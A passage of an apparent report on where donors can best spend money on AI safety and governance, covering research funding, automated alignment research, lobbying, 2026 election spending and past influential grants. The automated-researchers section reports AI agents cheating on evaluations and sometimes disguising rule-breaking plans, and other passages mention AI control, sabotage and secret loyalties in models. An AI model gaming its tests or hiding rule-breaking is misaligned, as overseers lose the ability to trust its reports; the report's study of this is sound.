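Large fields may also be harder for new ideas to enter. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most-cited works tended to stay the most cited, and new papers tended to get little attention unless they built on those works. Chu and Evans say in their supplementary information that they can't rule out age as the cause. A field might settle on a few central works as it gets older, and then grow because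 it has settled. Either explanation favours funding a field while it is young, although many young fields never produce much.

The choice of researcher may matter as much as the choice of field. Average returns to science funding are substantial, but how they vary between researchers is largely unknown. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) try to fill this gap in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*.

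### Who works on AI safety and governance

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, advocacy and training newcomers. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the relevant staff at each, which is especially difficult for AI companies. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. If both sets of estimates are roughly right, the technical workforce doubled in three years and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold, so policy is less neglected than it was.

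Funders still seem to favour technical research. Coefficient Giving made $140 million in technical grants in one year, which is large compared with PierreChuzeville's baseline of $220 million for the whole field in 2025, though the two figures may use different definitions and cover different periods. AI companies also fund their own safety research.

Neither McAleese's estimate nor PierreChuzeville's separates out work on concentration of power or post-AGI institutions. The best clue is Michael Dickens's review of the field for Rethink Priorities. He groups AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment with several other problems, such as the welfare of digital minds, and says, without naming them, that some enormous issues in the group have only one person in the world working on them.

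A survey of experts could show whether the neglected directions are also promising. The closest example is a 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research on their importance and on whether about $10 million over two years would bring a significant advance. Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception ranked near the top. But the survey didn't measure how neglected each area was, and it covered only technical research, so a funder can't use it to judge whether $10 million would achieve more if spent on designing post-AGI institutions.

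### The case for advocacy

Dickens recommends policy advocacy over both technical and policy research, largely because it gets less funding. He says many grantmakers already look for neglected technical ideas. Within policy, he cites Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group and used LinkedIn profiles to count three governance researchers for every advocate. Dickens's top two projects for reducing AI risk are talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. Both can produce results within a few years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25–75%.

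The figures behind this are rough. The summary of Dickens's review, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts funding for getting safety policies adopted at less than 10% of funding for research, but Dickens writes in the main text that he hasn't seriously tried to estimate how much work goes into each. A threefold gap in staff is also fairly weak evidence. Under the logarithmic rule, it makes the next advocate three times as valuable as the next researcher, all else being equal, but differences in difficulty or importance could easily outweigh that, so three researchers per advocate may be about right.

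His other reasons don't depend on neglect. The public likes AI regulation, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that failed only because the governor vetoed it. Research does most good when there is time to build a consensus, and he doubts there is. He worries most about the objection that advocacy could backfire, because some people he respects believe it does so by default. He thinks people who gave past warnings did encourage others to build powerful AI by telling them how important it was. To avoid this, he suggests stressing that AI could be dangerous no matter who builds it. That may be good advice for preventing extinction, but it is of little use to a donor who cares about who ends up in charge.

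Dickens decided not to prioritise coups and gradual disempowerment, even though he thinks they are more neglected than misalignment. He argues that there is little benefit in working on these problems now if transformative AI can help people solve them, and little hope of solving them in time if it can't, for instance because power is already locked in. He is quite uncertain about this and says the decision deserved more attention than he gave it.

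Some measures against a coup are more like ordinary legislation, although the dilemma assumes that these problems are research puzzles that need a full solution before AGI. For example, a rule that no single official may give secret instructions to military AI systems could be useful without a complete theory of post-AGI politics. If Dickens is right that drafting bills can produce results quickly, that seems to apply to a bill containing this rule too. His case for advocacy therefore gives a funder some reason to reconsider the directions he set aside.

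### One direction that spread and one that didn't

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the most widely adopted idea from AI safety research. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, among 37 projects. One of the smaller grants went to Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, for work on how humans could oversee AI systems. Two years later, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

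The grant probably deserves little of the credit. Computer scientists were already training machines on human feedback before 2015, with ordinary academic funding, and OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the decisive work. Companies also badly needed a way to make language models follow instructions, so somebody would very likely have developed one. It's also unclear whether the method's spread made the world safer, because it made chatbots much easier to sell. Christiano defended the work in 2023 as good on balance, partly because he thought it had sped up AI only modestly.

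Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would make decisions or trust a more capable successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the main organization doing it, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14 million between 2016 and 2020 for this and other research. Few universities or companies wanted the work, so most of it wouldn't have happened without donors. But AI companies don't build their systems on it, and in 2024 MIRI turned to communications and policy and stopped supporting its agent foundations team.

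In the first case, the research spread because companies wanted it, and for the same reason they would have paid for it themselves. In the second, the research depended almost entirely on donors but had little effect on AI. Two cases are too few to prove anything, and theory can take decades to become useful. Still, these cases suggest that donors should look for work that companies or governments would use but won't pay to develop.

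AI control may be an example. Redwood Research worked on other safety problems before turning in 2023 to control, the study of how to get useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to sabotage it. The UK government's AI Security Institute now has its own control team. Redwood's donors funded a group that was free to change topics, and did not choose control in advance. Myers found that established scientists are reluctant to make roughly this kind of change.

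### When the researcher is an AI agent

All these estimates could become out of date if AI agents make research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in smaller models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each on a single processor for about half an hour and shared the results. A separate program scored the trained models on several public tests and rejected methods that damaged the models' general abilities.

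Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures they worked on. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

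Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted their ideas once and couldn't improve them after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates how good the winner is because the scores are noisy. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

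An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human. At the agent rate, five agents would cost $128 for 6.4 hours and $960 for a full 48-hour run. One human idea could cost up to $1,200. The agent figures exclude the processors, the staff who built the system and the work of choosing good tests, so the real saving is smaller. But $100,000 would still pay for the model use in about 100 full runs.

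Expert guidance didn't seem to help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. A donor's technical ideas may therefore not improve the agents' results.

AI agents now let small funders afford research that used to need a laboratory, but large funders and AI companies can buy far more of them, and the companies can use new models before anyone else. Once a good test exists, these larger organisations could fill most of the research gaps around it within weeks. A small technical grant would then have almost no counterfactual effect.

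Agents haven't filled the gaps yet. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report having far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, though some tried to disguise plans that broke the rules. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

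The bigger limit is that agents need something to measure. When they optimised against only one test, their methods didn't generalise, and for a new or rare failure there may be no test at all. Political questions are even harder to test. No program can score whether a charter would stop one government from seizing a shared AGI project, because that depends on how people would behave in a crisis that has never happened. Agents could draft many charters quickly, but people would still have to judge them.

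So cheap agents probably shift a small funder's best opportunities from finding solutions to defining problems. One of the ten failures was power seeking by an AI system, but none was secret loyalty to a particular person, the kind of fault that would help a chief executive or president seize power. A small team could build tests for secret loyalty. If the tests were good, companies could spend thousands of dollars running agents on them for every dollar the team had spent.

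### From a result to a change in who holds power

Azoulay and colleagues could trace money from grants to papers to company patents because each step leaves a written record. No such record connects a research result to a political outcome. A legislator may use an idea without knowing where it came from, and a company that decides not to build a secret loyalty into its model produces no event that researchers could count.

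Research funding may also have unwelcome effects. Better methods for making AI systems obey should make an AI takeover less likely, but they also give the systems' owners a more obedient workforce. If Forethought is right that an AGI will obey its company by default, successful alignment research could make rule by a company more likely as it makes an AI takeover less likely. That may well be an improvement, but it would not by itself share power among democracies.

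Research that restrains the owners is harder to get adopted, because the owners decide whether to use it. Companies adopted human feedback because it improved their products. A chief executive who wants the option of giving a model secret loyalties has less reason to adopt a test for them, and a company could refuse to run the test or keep the results private. Getting companies to run it and disclose the results takes a law, a condition in a government contract or pressure from customers. Dickens points out that safety research in general reduces risk only if governments and companies adopt it. He could name only three organisations that draft legislation on existential risk from AI, and one of them was mostly defunct.

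## Measured effects of lobbying and campaign money

Political spending is better documented than research. American super PACs and lobbyists have to disclose what they spend, and election results and the fate of bills are public. The records are still easy to misread, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway. The most useful studies separate the effect of the money from the donor's choice of where to spend it.

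### What campaign contact does to votes

Researchers can measure the effect of campaigning by contacting some voters at random and leaving similar voters alone. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. They found that contact in the last two months of a general election had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their best guess was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and the most optimistic reading of the evidence was one in 175.

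A campaign that reached all 300,000 voters in a district would gain about 375 votes on the best guess and about 1,700 on the optimistic one. If all of those votes came from the opponent, the margin would move by 0.25 or 1.1 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

In most of the new experiments, a national canvassing organisation recruited voters into an online survey on many topics. Canvassers then visited them and gave some, chosen at random, a pitch for a candidate and the others a placebo message. Later surveys compared the two groups. A rival campaign didn't know which voters had heard the pitch, so it couldn't have cancelled the effect by replying only to them. The effect was therefore zero because the pitch itself didn't work, not because two sides were spending against each other, as might happen in a contest function.

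Kalla and Broockman think the main reason is the party label. By the end of a general election campaign, most voters have heard the arguments and returned to their usual party. Contact many months earlier did change minds, by about three percentage points on average if one noisy study is left out. Where researchers measured the effect again later, it had faded before election day. Contact had clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

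There are exceptions even in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation used early experiments to find voters who were open to persuasion. In one state, targeting these voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. But finding them takes time and skill, and the method worked only in some elections.

Kalla and Broockman had fewer studies of television and online advertising, so the experiments are weaker evidence about those. The experiments also don't cover turnout or a candidate's choice of positions. Still, they give a small funder a reason to prefer primaries, where fewer people vote and money has a better chance of changing minds.

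### Small odds and large prizes

Lobbyists try to influence legislators rather than voters. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied every energy policy introduced in the US Congress in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. Legislators often move a proposal from one bill to another, so Kang compared the wording of bill sections to track each proposal. A solar tax credit, for example, failed in an energy bill and then passed as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Kang identified 538 policies, of which 45 became law.

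Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years. They had to report their total spending and the issues they worked on, but not how much they spent on each policy. Kang estimated those amounts with a model in which coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy each spend on a policy until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit.

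On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points. At least one coalition lobbied on 460 of the policies, so in total lobbying changed the outcome of about 0.23 policies in expectation.

| Spending by a coalition that lobbies alone | Most it can add to a policy's chance | Most it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
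| $3 million | 0.050 points | 1.19 points |

Opposing lobbying only partly explains why the effect is small. When coalitions lobbied on both sides of a policy, about 20% of their combined effect cancelled out. Returns also diminish quickly, and the first $66,000 has about a third of the effect of $3 million.

Lobbying was still profitable because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, by Kang's estimate. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. It would break even if the money moved the odds in its favor by 0.036 percentage points. A change of 0.09 points would bring an expected gain of about $720,000, a profit of nearly 150%. Kang's estimates of the average return range from 137% for renewables to 152% for oil and gas.

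These returns are less certain than they look. The model assumes that companies stop spending when another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Since earlier dollars achieve more than later ones, this assumption guarantees that the average dollar looks profitable. The policy values are at least plausible, since the policies that authorised federal spending on private companies averaged $736 million each.

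A donor can use the same reasoning. If a law would do $800 million worth of good, a 0.09-point increase in its chance of passing is worth $720,000 in expectation. But the donor would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of changing the outcome. A company that lobbies on hundreds of policies for decades can wait for an occasional success, whereas a donor who cares about one AI law before AGI arrives probably gets one or two attempts.

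The gap between the table's two columns matters most to a donor choosing a strategy. In Kang's main model, blocking a policy is more than 20 times as easy as passing one. But the estimate for $3 million of opposition is imprecise, and its confidence interval just includes zero. Kang also found that the gap may disappear under a different formula for how spending affects the odds.

Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on the 2009 American climate bill. Lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was found to be significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain.

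### Money and policy change across 98 issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied a wider range of subjects. They chose 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002 and followed each for four years. According to UNC Endeavors, they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, advocates and officials, examined 20,000 lobbying reports, and found no correlation between money spent and which side won.

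According to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

One of the failures was a campaign to abolish a 3% telephone tax that Congress had introduced to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported the campaign, and nobody organised against it. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and when supporters tried to attach the repeal to a spending bill, the president vetoed that bill for other reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the repeal died in committee. Supporters of a bill have to win at every stage, while opponents only have to stop it once, and a bill can fail without any opposition if time runs out.

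Money may still affect results even if the correlation between them is weak. If both sides raise more money whenever an issue is important, their spending can cancel out and hide any link with the result. Groups may also spend most when they expect to lose. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a small number of established groups may have influence that total spending doesn't capture, because Congress tends to adopt the policies they favour. That is discouraging for a new funder, because money alone wouldn't buy the position those groups already hold.

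### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of AI donors spent heavily against each other in the November 2026 US congressional elections. One, Public First, supports stricter regulation, and Anthropic is one of its main funders. The other, Leading the Future, favors light federal regulation. Its funders include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

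NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its races were still uncalled, including the one for Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate seat in Mississippi, so its final total could be from 39 to 43. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Democrats held the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. The Senate totals include all 100 seats but don't show who won in Mississippi.

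In September, Scripps News found Federal Election Commission records of $125 million in donations to Leading the Future, less than the $140 million in commitments the group had announced. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That is enough to cover the $63 million in spending that Public First claims, but doesn't confirm it.

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but these rates are very weak evidence of which group had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. If it had backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance, it would have expected about 41 wins in 48 races (85%) even if its money had no effect. A group that backed 17 candidates with a 60% chance each would have expected about 10 wins (59%).

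Even a substantial effect would be hard to detect in only 17 races. If Public First's money had raised each candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the candidates it backed would have won 1.7 more races on average. Luck alone typically shifts the number of wins in 17 even races by about two.

The national swing makes the count even harder to interpret. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says that Public First did better with the Democrats it backed than with the Republicans. One would expect that result whatever Public First did, since Democrats won seats that year in states as conservative as South Carolina.

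Primaries are a better place to look for an effect. UA.News reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them because it thought the money would do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* reports that a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a challenge from the left, and that she "sailed" to victory. NDTV Profit calls the result narrow. The $1.6 million may have saved her seat if it was, but otherwise she probably didn't need the money.

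### New York and South Carolina

The most expensive fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, ran for the US House. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost.

Tullock's formula would have given Bores's side a 65% chance of winning with those two sums. A side with that chance still loses about one time in three, so one loss doesn't refute the formula. The formula also leaves out everything else in the race, such as the other candidates, their own money and what voters thought of Bores. The loss does show that outspending an opponent by nearly two to one doesn't guarantee a seat, even in the kind of election where persuasion works best.

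Leading the Future won, but according to NDTV Profit, the race also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. That is about three times what the group had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, later distanced himself from it. A funder who plans a political attack should allow for this sort of reaction.

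In South Carolina, the industry backed Republican Senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Miller and colleagues report that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the last weeks of Graham's campaign through two committees. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's own spending on her at more than $4.1 million.

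Some campaigners took this as proof that AI industry support hurts a candidate. It may have hurt Graham, but the money arrived as the seat began to look vulnerable, so Graham was probably already in trouble. Late money often goes to candidates who are losing ground, which can make spending look harmful even when it helps a little.

### Much larger sums

Both AI networks were small next to the biggest spenders. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, about seven times as much as Public First. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

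| Spender | Total in the 2026 cycle | Prominent target | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund (Republican) | Over $558 million | Its five most expensive races | Lost all five | The Straits Times |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | $205 million for Ken Paxton, Texas Senate | Lost | The Straits Times |
| Fairshake | $166 million | $64 million against Sherrod Brown, Ohio Senate | Brown won | The Straits Times |
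| Public First | Over $63 million | $15 million for Alex Bores, New York House primary | Lost | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | $8 million against Bores | Bores lost | NDTV Profit |

The Texas and Ohio results fit the experiments, since both were general elections with clear party labels and a strong national mood. But they don't prove that $205 million had no effect, because Paxton might have lost by more without it. Democratic candidates in the competitive Senate races also easily outspent their Republican opponents, though Republican groups dominated outside spending.

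Donors did better in opposing California's Proposition 40, which would have put a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Opponents raised more than $375 million and outspent supporters 250 to 1, and on election night the measure appeared to be heading for defeat. The opponents had no party label to overcome, and they were defending the existing law. However, a modest funder could not come close to a 250-to-1 advantage, and voters might have rejected the tax anyway.

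### Changing behaviour without changing the winner

Money could also work by frightening legislators. A member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and the donors would get what they wanted without spending anything in that member's district.

For example, suppose a legislator thinks that a hostile $8 million campaign would cut their chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, and that supporting regulation has a 1 in 20 chance of provoking one. Supporting regulation then lowers their overall chance of re-election by half a percentage point. That is a small reduction for a legislator who cares about the issue, but it may deter one who doesn't.

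Money limits this threat. Attacking one in 20 of the House's 435 members at $8 million each would cost about $175 million, more than Leading the Future had raised by September. But members don't know which of them will be attacked, so a few well-publicised attacks could worry many of them.

Legislators can also fear voters. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that legislators would fear those voters more than the industry's money. If legislators lose more than half a point with voters by opposing regulation, the threat in the example fails.

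Candidates who received industry money have not consistently supported the industry's positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed American innovation and competitiveness, much as the group does. But he may have already held that view, and the group may have backed him because of it.

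The same problem applies to Public First. It supported Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, who joined two Democrats after the election in releasing an outline of an AI bill. She had already introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so the donors probably chose an ally rather than creating one. Keeping an ally in office can still matter, but only if she would otherwise have lost.

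A proper test would compare similar legislators, some facing a dangerous primary and some not, before and after Bores's defeat. It would still miss the bills that nobody wrote. Kang raises the same problem about lobbying, because the energy study starts with policies that someone had already introduced and can't count those that the industry's presence kept off the agenda. Deterrence could therefore be the largest effect of political money or have almost no effect.

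### The fight over state AI laws

The two networks disagree most clearly about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies want one national standard. Many supporters of regulation want states to keep the power to pass stricter laws, at least until Congress passes a strong law.

The industry has had the president's support for much of its campaign to block state AI laws, but Congress still hasn't passed a law that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and withheld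 some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

In early June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In return, states couldn't add new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

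The draft containing pre-emption came out before Bores's primary, so that concession was not a result of his defeat.

The election strengthened the other side. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She hasn't released the full text.

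As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, has asked Congress to let states keep their authority over consumers, workers and children. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the three-year clause at a debate on 1 December because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The industry's representative at the debate said the aim was a consistent national approach, not pre-emption for its own sake.

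Both sides can probably block each other in the next Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 more votes in the House. A Republican bill that voided state laws would now have to pass a Democratic House.

If the deadlock continues, state laws stay in force, so a donor who wants to protect them only has to help block any federal bill that would override them. Kang's main estimates suggest that blocking a bill is cheaper than passing one. A donor who wants new federal rules has to help pass a bill. Leading the Future can block new federal rules fairly easily, but it needs Congress to act if it wants to remove the state laws.

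Gridlock in Congress doesn't protect state laws. Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Six months later, Public First helped Manny Rutinel, one of the original act's architects, win a seat in Congress, but the law that had led the group to support him had already been replaced.

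### From a law to a lasting political order

The FRONTIER Act deals more with what companies must reveal than with who may give an AGI orders, and it would not decide who holds power after AGI. Its audits might catch a company training a model to obey its chief executive in secret, if the auditors knew how to look.

Kang's figures give a rough idea of how much the extra step costs. Suppose a law would cut the chance of a corporate coup by one percentage point. A lone supporter who spends $3 million raises the law's chance of passing by at most five basis points. This cuts the chance of a coup by at most 0.05 basis points, at a cost of at least $60 million per basis point. The first $66,000 is much better value, at about $4 million per basis point, but very little further reduction is available at that price. If a bill would instead raise the chance of a coup by one percentage point, $3 million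 spent against it could reduce that chance for as little as $2.5 million per basis point.

Campaign money affects laws less directly than lobbying does. If $15 million raised a candidate's chance of winning by 10 points, and having that candidate in Congress raised the same law's chance of passing by one point, each basis point of the political outcome would cost $150 million. The candidate would also vote on many other bills, some of which might matter more.

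The lobbying figures come from energy policies almost 20 years ago, and the effects of the law and the candidate are invented. Whatever the true figures are, a law that can shift the outcome by at most one percentage point can't close a gap that needs a shift of 2.5 points, however much a donor spends on passing it.

The law also has to work when someone tries to take power. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it. A federal act might last longer, but the president runs the agencies that would enforce it. If the president is taking control, or supports the company that is, an audit requirement may do little unless courts, officials or soldiers are willing to act on what the auditors find.

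## Past grants credited with political change

Courts can stop a president or a company from seizing power only if judges are willing to rule against them, and private donors have changed how American judges rule. Admirers of philanthropy also credit donors with building the conservative legal movement, securing Soviet nuclear weapons and preparing American controls on chip exports. The evidence for these four cases ranges from a careful statistical comparison to little more than a sequence of dates. (Sums in today's money are rough conversions using US consumer prices.)

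### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began teaching economics to federal judges at a resort in Florida. His teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Any federal judge could apply, the programme paid their expenses, and places went to whoever applied first. By 1990 about 40% of sitting federal judges had taken the course, according to *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, by Henry Butler (1999). Butler, a friend of Manne's, had once run the programme and resigned in anger.

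Manne raised early money by writing to eleven large corporations, stressing antitrust law, and each gave $10,000. That $110,000 would be worth roughly $600,000 to $900,000 today, depending on the year of the gifts. Foundations later paid the judges' direct costs. As a rough guess, the total was $9 million in today's money, assuming 24 courses of 25 judges at $15,000 a judge.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared each judge's rulings before and after the course with those of judges who attended in other years. The courses were oversubscribed for about a decade, so when a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so trained judges heard much the same mix of cases as untrained ones.

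After the course, appeals judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The effect was smaller, and possibly zero, for drug crimes. In his lectures, Friedman had argued for legalising drugs.

In the study's main analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. That earlier shift disappears in several other versions of the analysis. The study also measures effects for only the first few years, because the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

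Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their most cautious estimate of its effect on conservative voting in economic cases, 5 points, by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. Their largest estimate, 30 points, would put the share at 60%, but it comes from a small sample. An earlier draft put the share at 28–42%, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* (2018). In a 2019 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that trained judges influenced untrained colleagues, but they found little evidence of this in the later version.

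Even the cautious estimate makes the course look cheap. Trained judges took part in 84,286 appeals decisions by 2005, and about 30% of appeals concern labour or regulation. If the course changed 5% of the votes in those cases, that is about 1,260 votes, at roughly $7,000 each. This assumes the effect lasted for the rest of a judge's career, which the study can't show. Many of those votes also wouldn't have changed the outcome of the case, because appeals judges usually sit in panels of three.

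By the same cautious estimate, the course persuaded about 9% of those who could be persuaded, whereas Kalla and Broockman's best guess for a general election campaign was one voter in 800. The judges spent two weeks with their teachers, and pricing rules had no party label to guide their opinions. Judge Robert Carter, a self-described progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he returned for two more programmes and told Butler he had learned to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

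Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges because it is a rigorous discipline whose teachers had reputations to protect. A course on how to stop an AI-enabled coup would have no comparable body of accepted theory. It could still teach judges some technical facts, such as how a developer might build a secret loyalty into a model.

### The conservative legal movement

Manne's courses were also part of a larger effort, so they and the conservative legal movement shouldn't count as two independent successes. The John M. Olin Foundation gave about $50 million to law and economics in law schools and another $20 million for research and special programmes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. That $70 million is about $150 million in today's money, if the typical dollar was given in the mid-1990s.

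The money paid for professorships, research centres, scholarships and courses. Manne had already started a summer school for law professors in 1971, and more than a thousand professors eventually attended his programmes. Those professors taught students who became lawyers and judges. By the 1990s some new judges had studied law and economics at university, which Butler thinks is one reason applications for the judges' course fell.

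A much smaller grant helped start the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. In 1982, a group backed by Olin and four other foundations gave $15,000 (about $50,000 today) for a student conference at Yale, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birth of the Federalist Society*. The speakers included the future Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. The organisers used the conference to launch a national society, which grew to more than 200 law school chapters and helped choose potential Supreme Court nominees for Donald Trump, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

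The $15,000 was a tiny part of the total cost, because donors supported the society for decades afterwards. The result also depended on Republican presidents, a friendly Senate and vacancies on the Court.

Steven Teles's 2008 history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, is the standard account. *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (Somin, 2009) summarises its argument that changing the law takes a supply of trained advocates, law firms and sympathetic judges, as well as demand from voters or interest groups. Teles also describes how business donors in the 1970s funded conservative public-interest law firms that achieved little, partly because the firms stayed too close to their donors' immediate concerns.

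Olin's influence is plausible, but nobody has tested it the way Ash and colleagues tested the judges' course. Philanthropy Roundtable considers it "highly doubtful" that law and economics would have taken root in the same way without Olin's support. Teles was more cautious about Olin's fellowships for aspiring law professors, writing that it was too early to judge them and hard to separate their effect from that of a changing legal culture.

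Gindis and Medema (2026), in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines, and the Origins of the Law and Economics Movement*, argue that Manne succeeded because law schools already wanted more social science. He also benefited from the failure of a rival movement, law and society, which had its own foundation funding and tried to bring sociology into legal study. A donor who backed social science in law schools in the 1960s could therefore have been right about the demand and still have funded the movement that failed.

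### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

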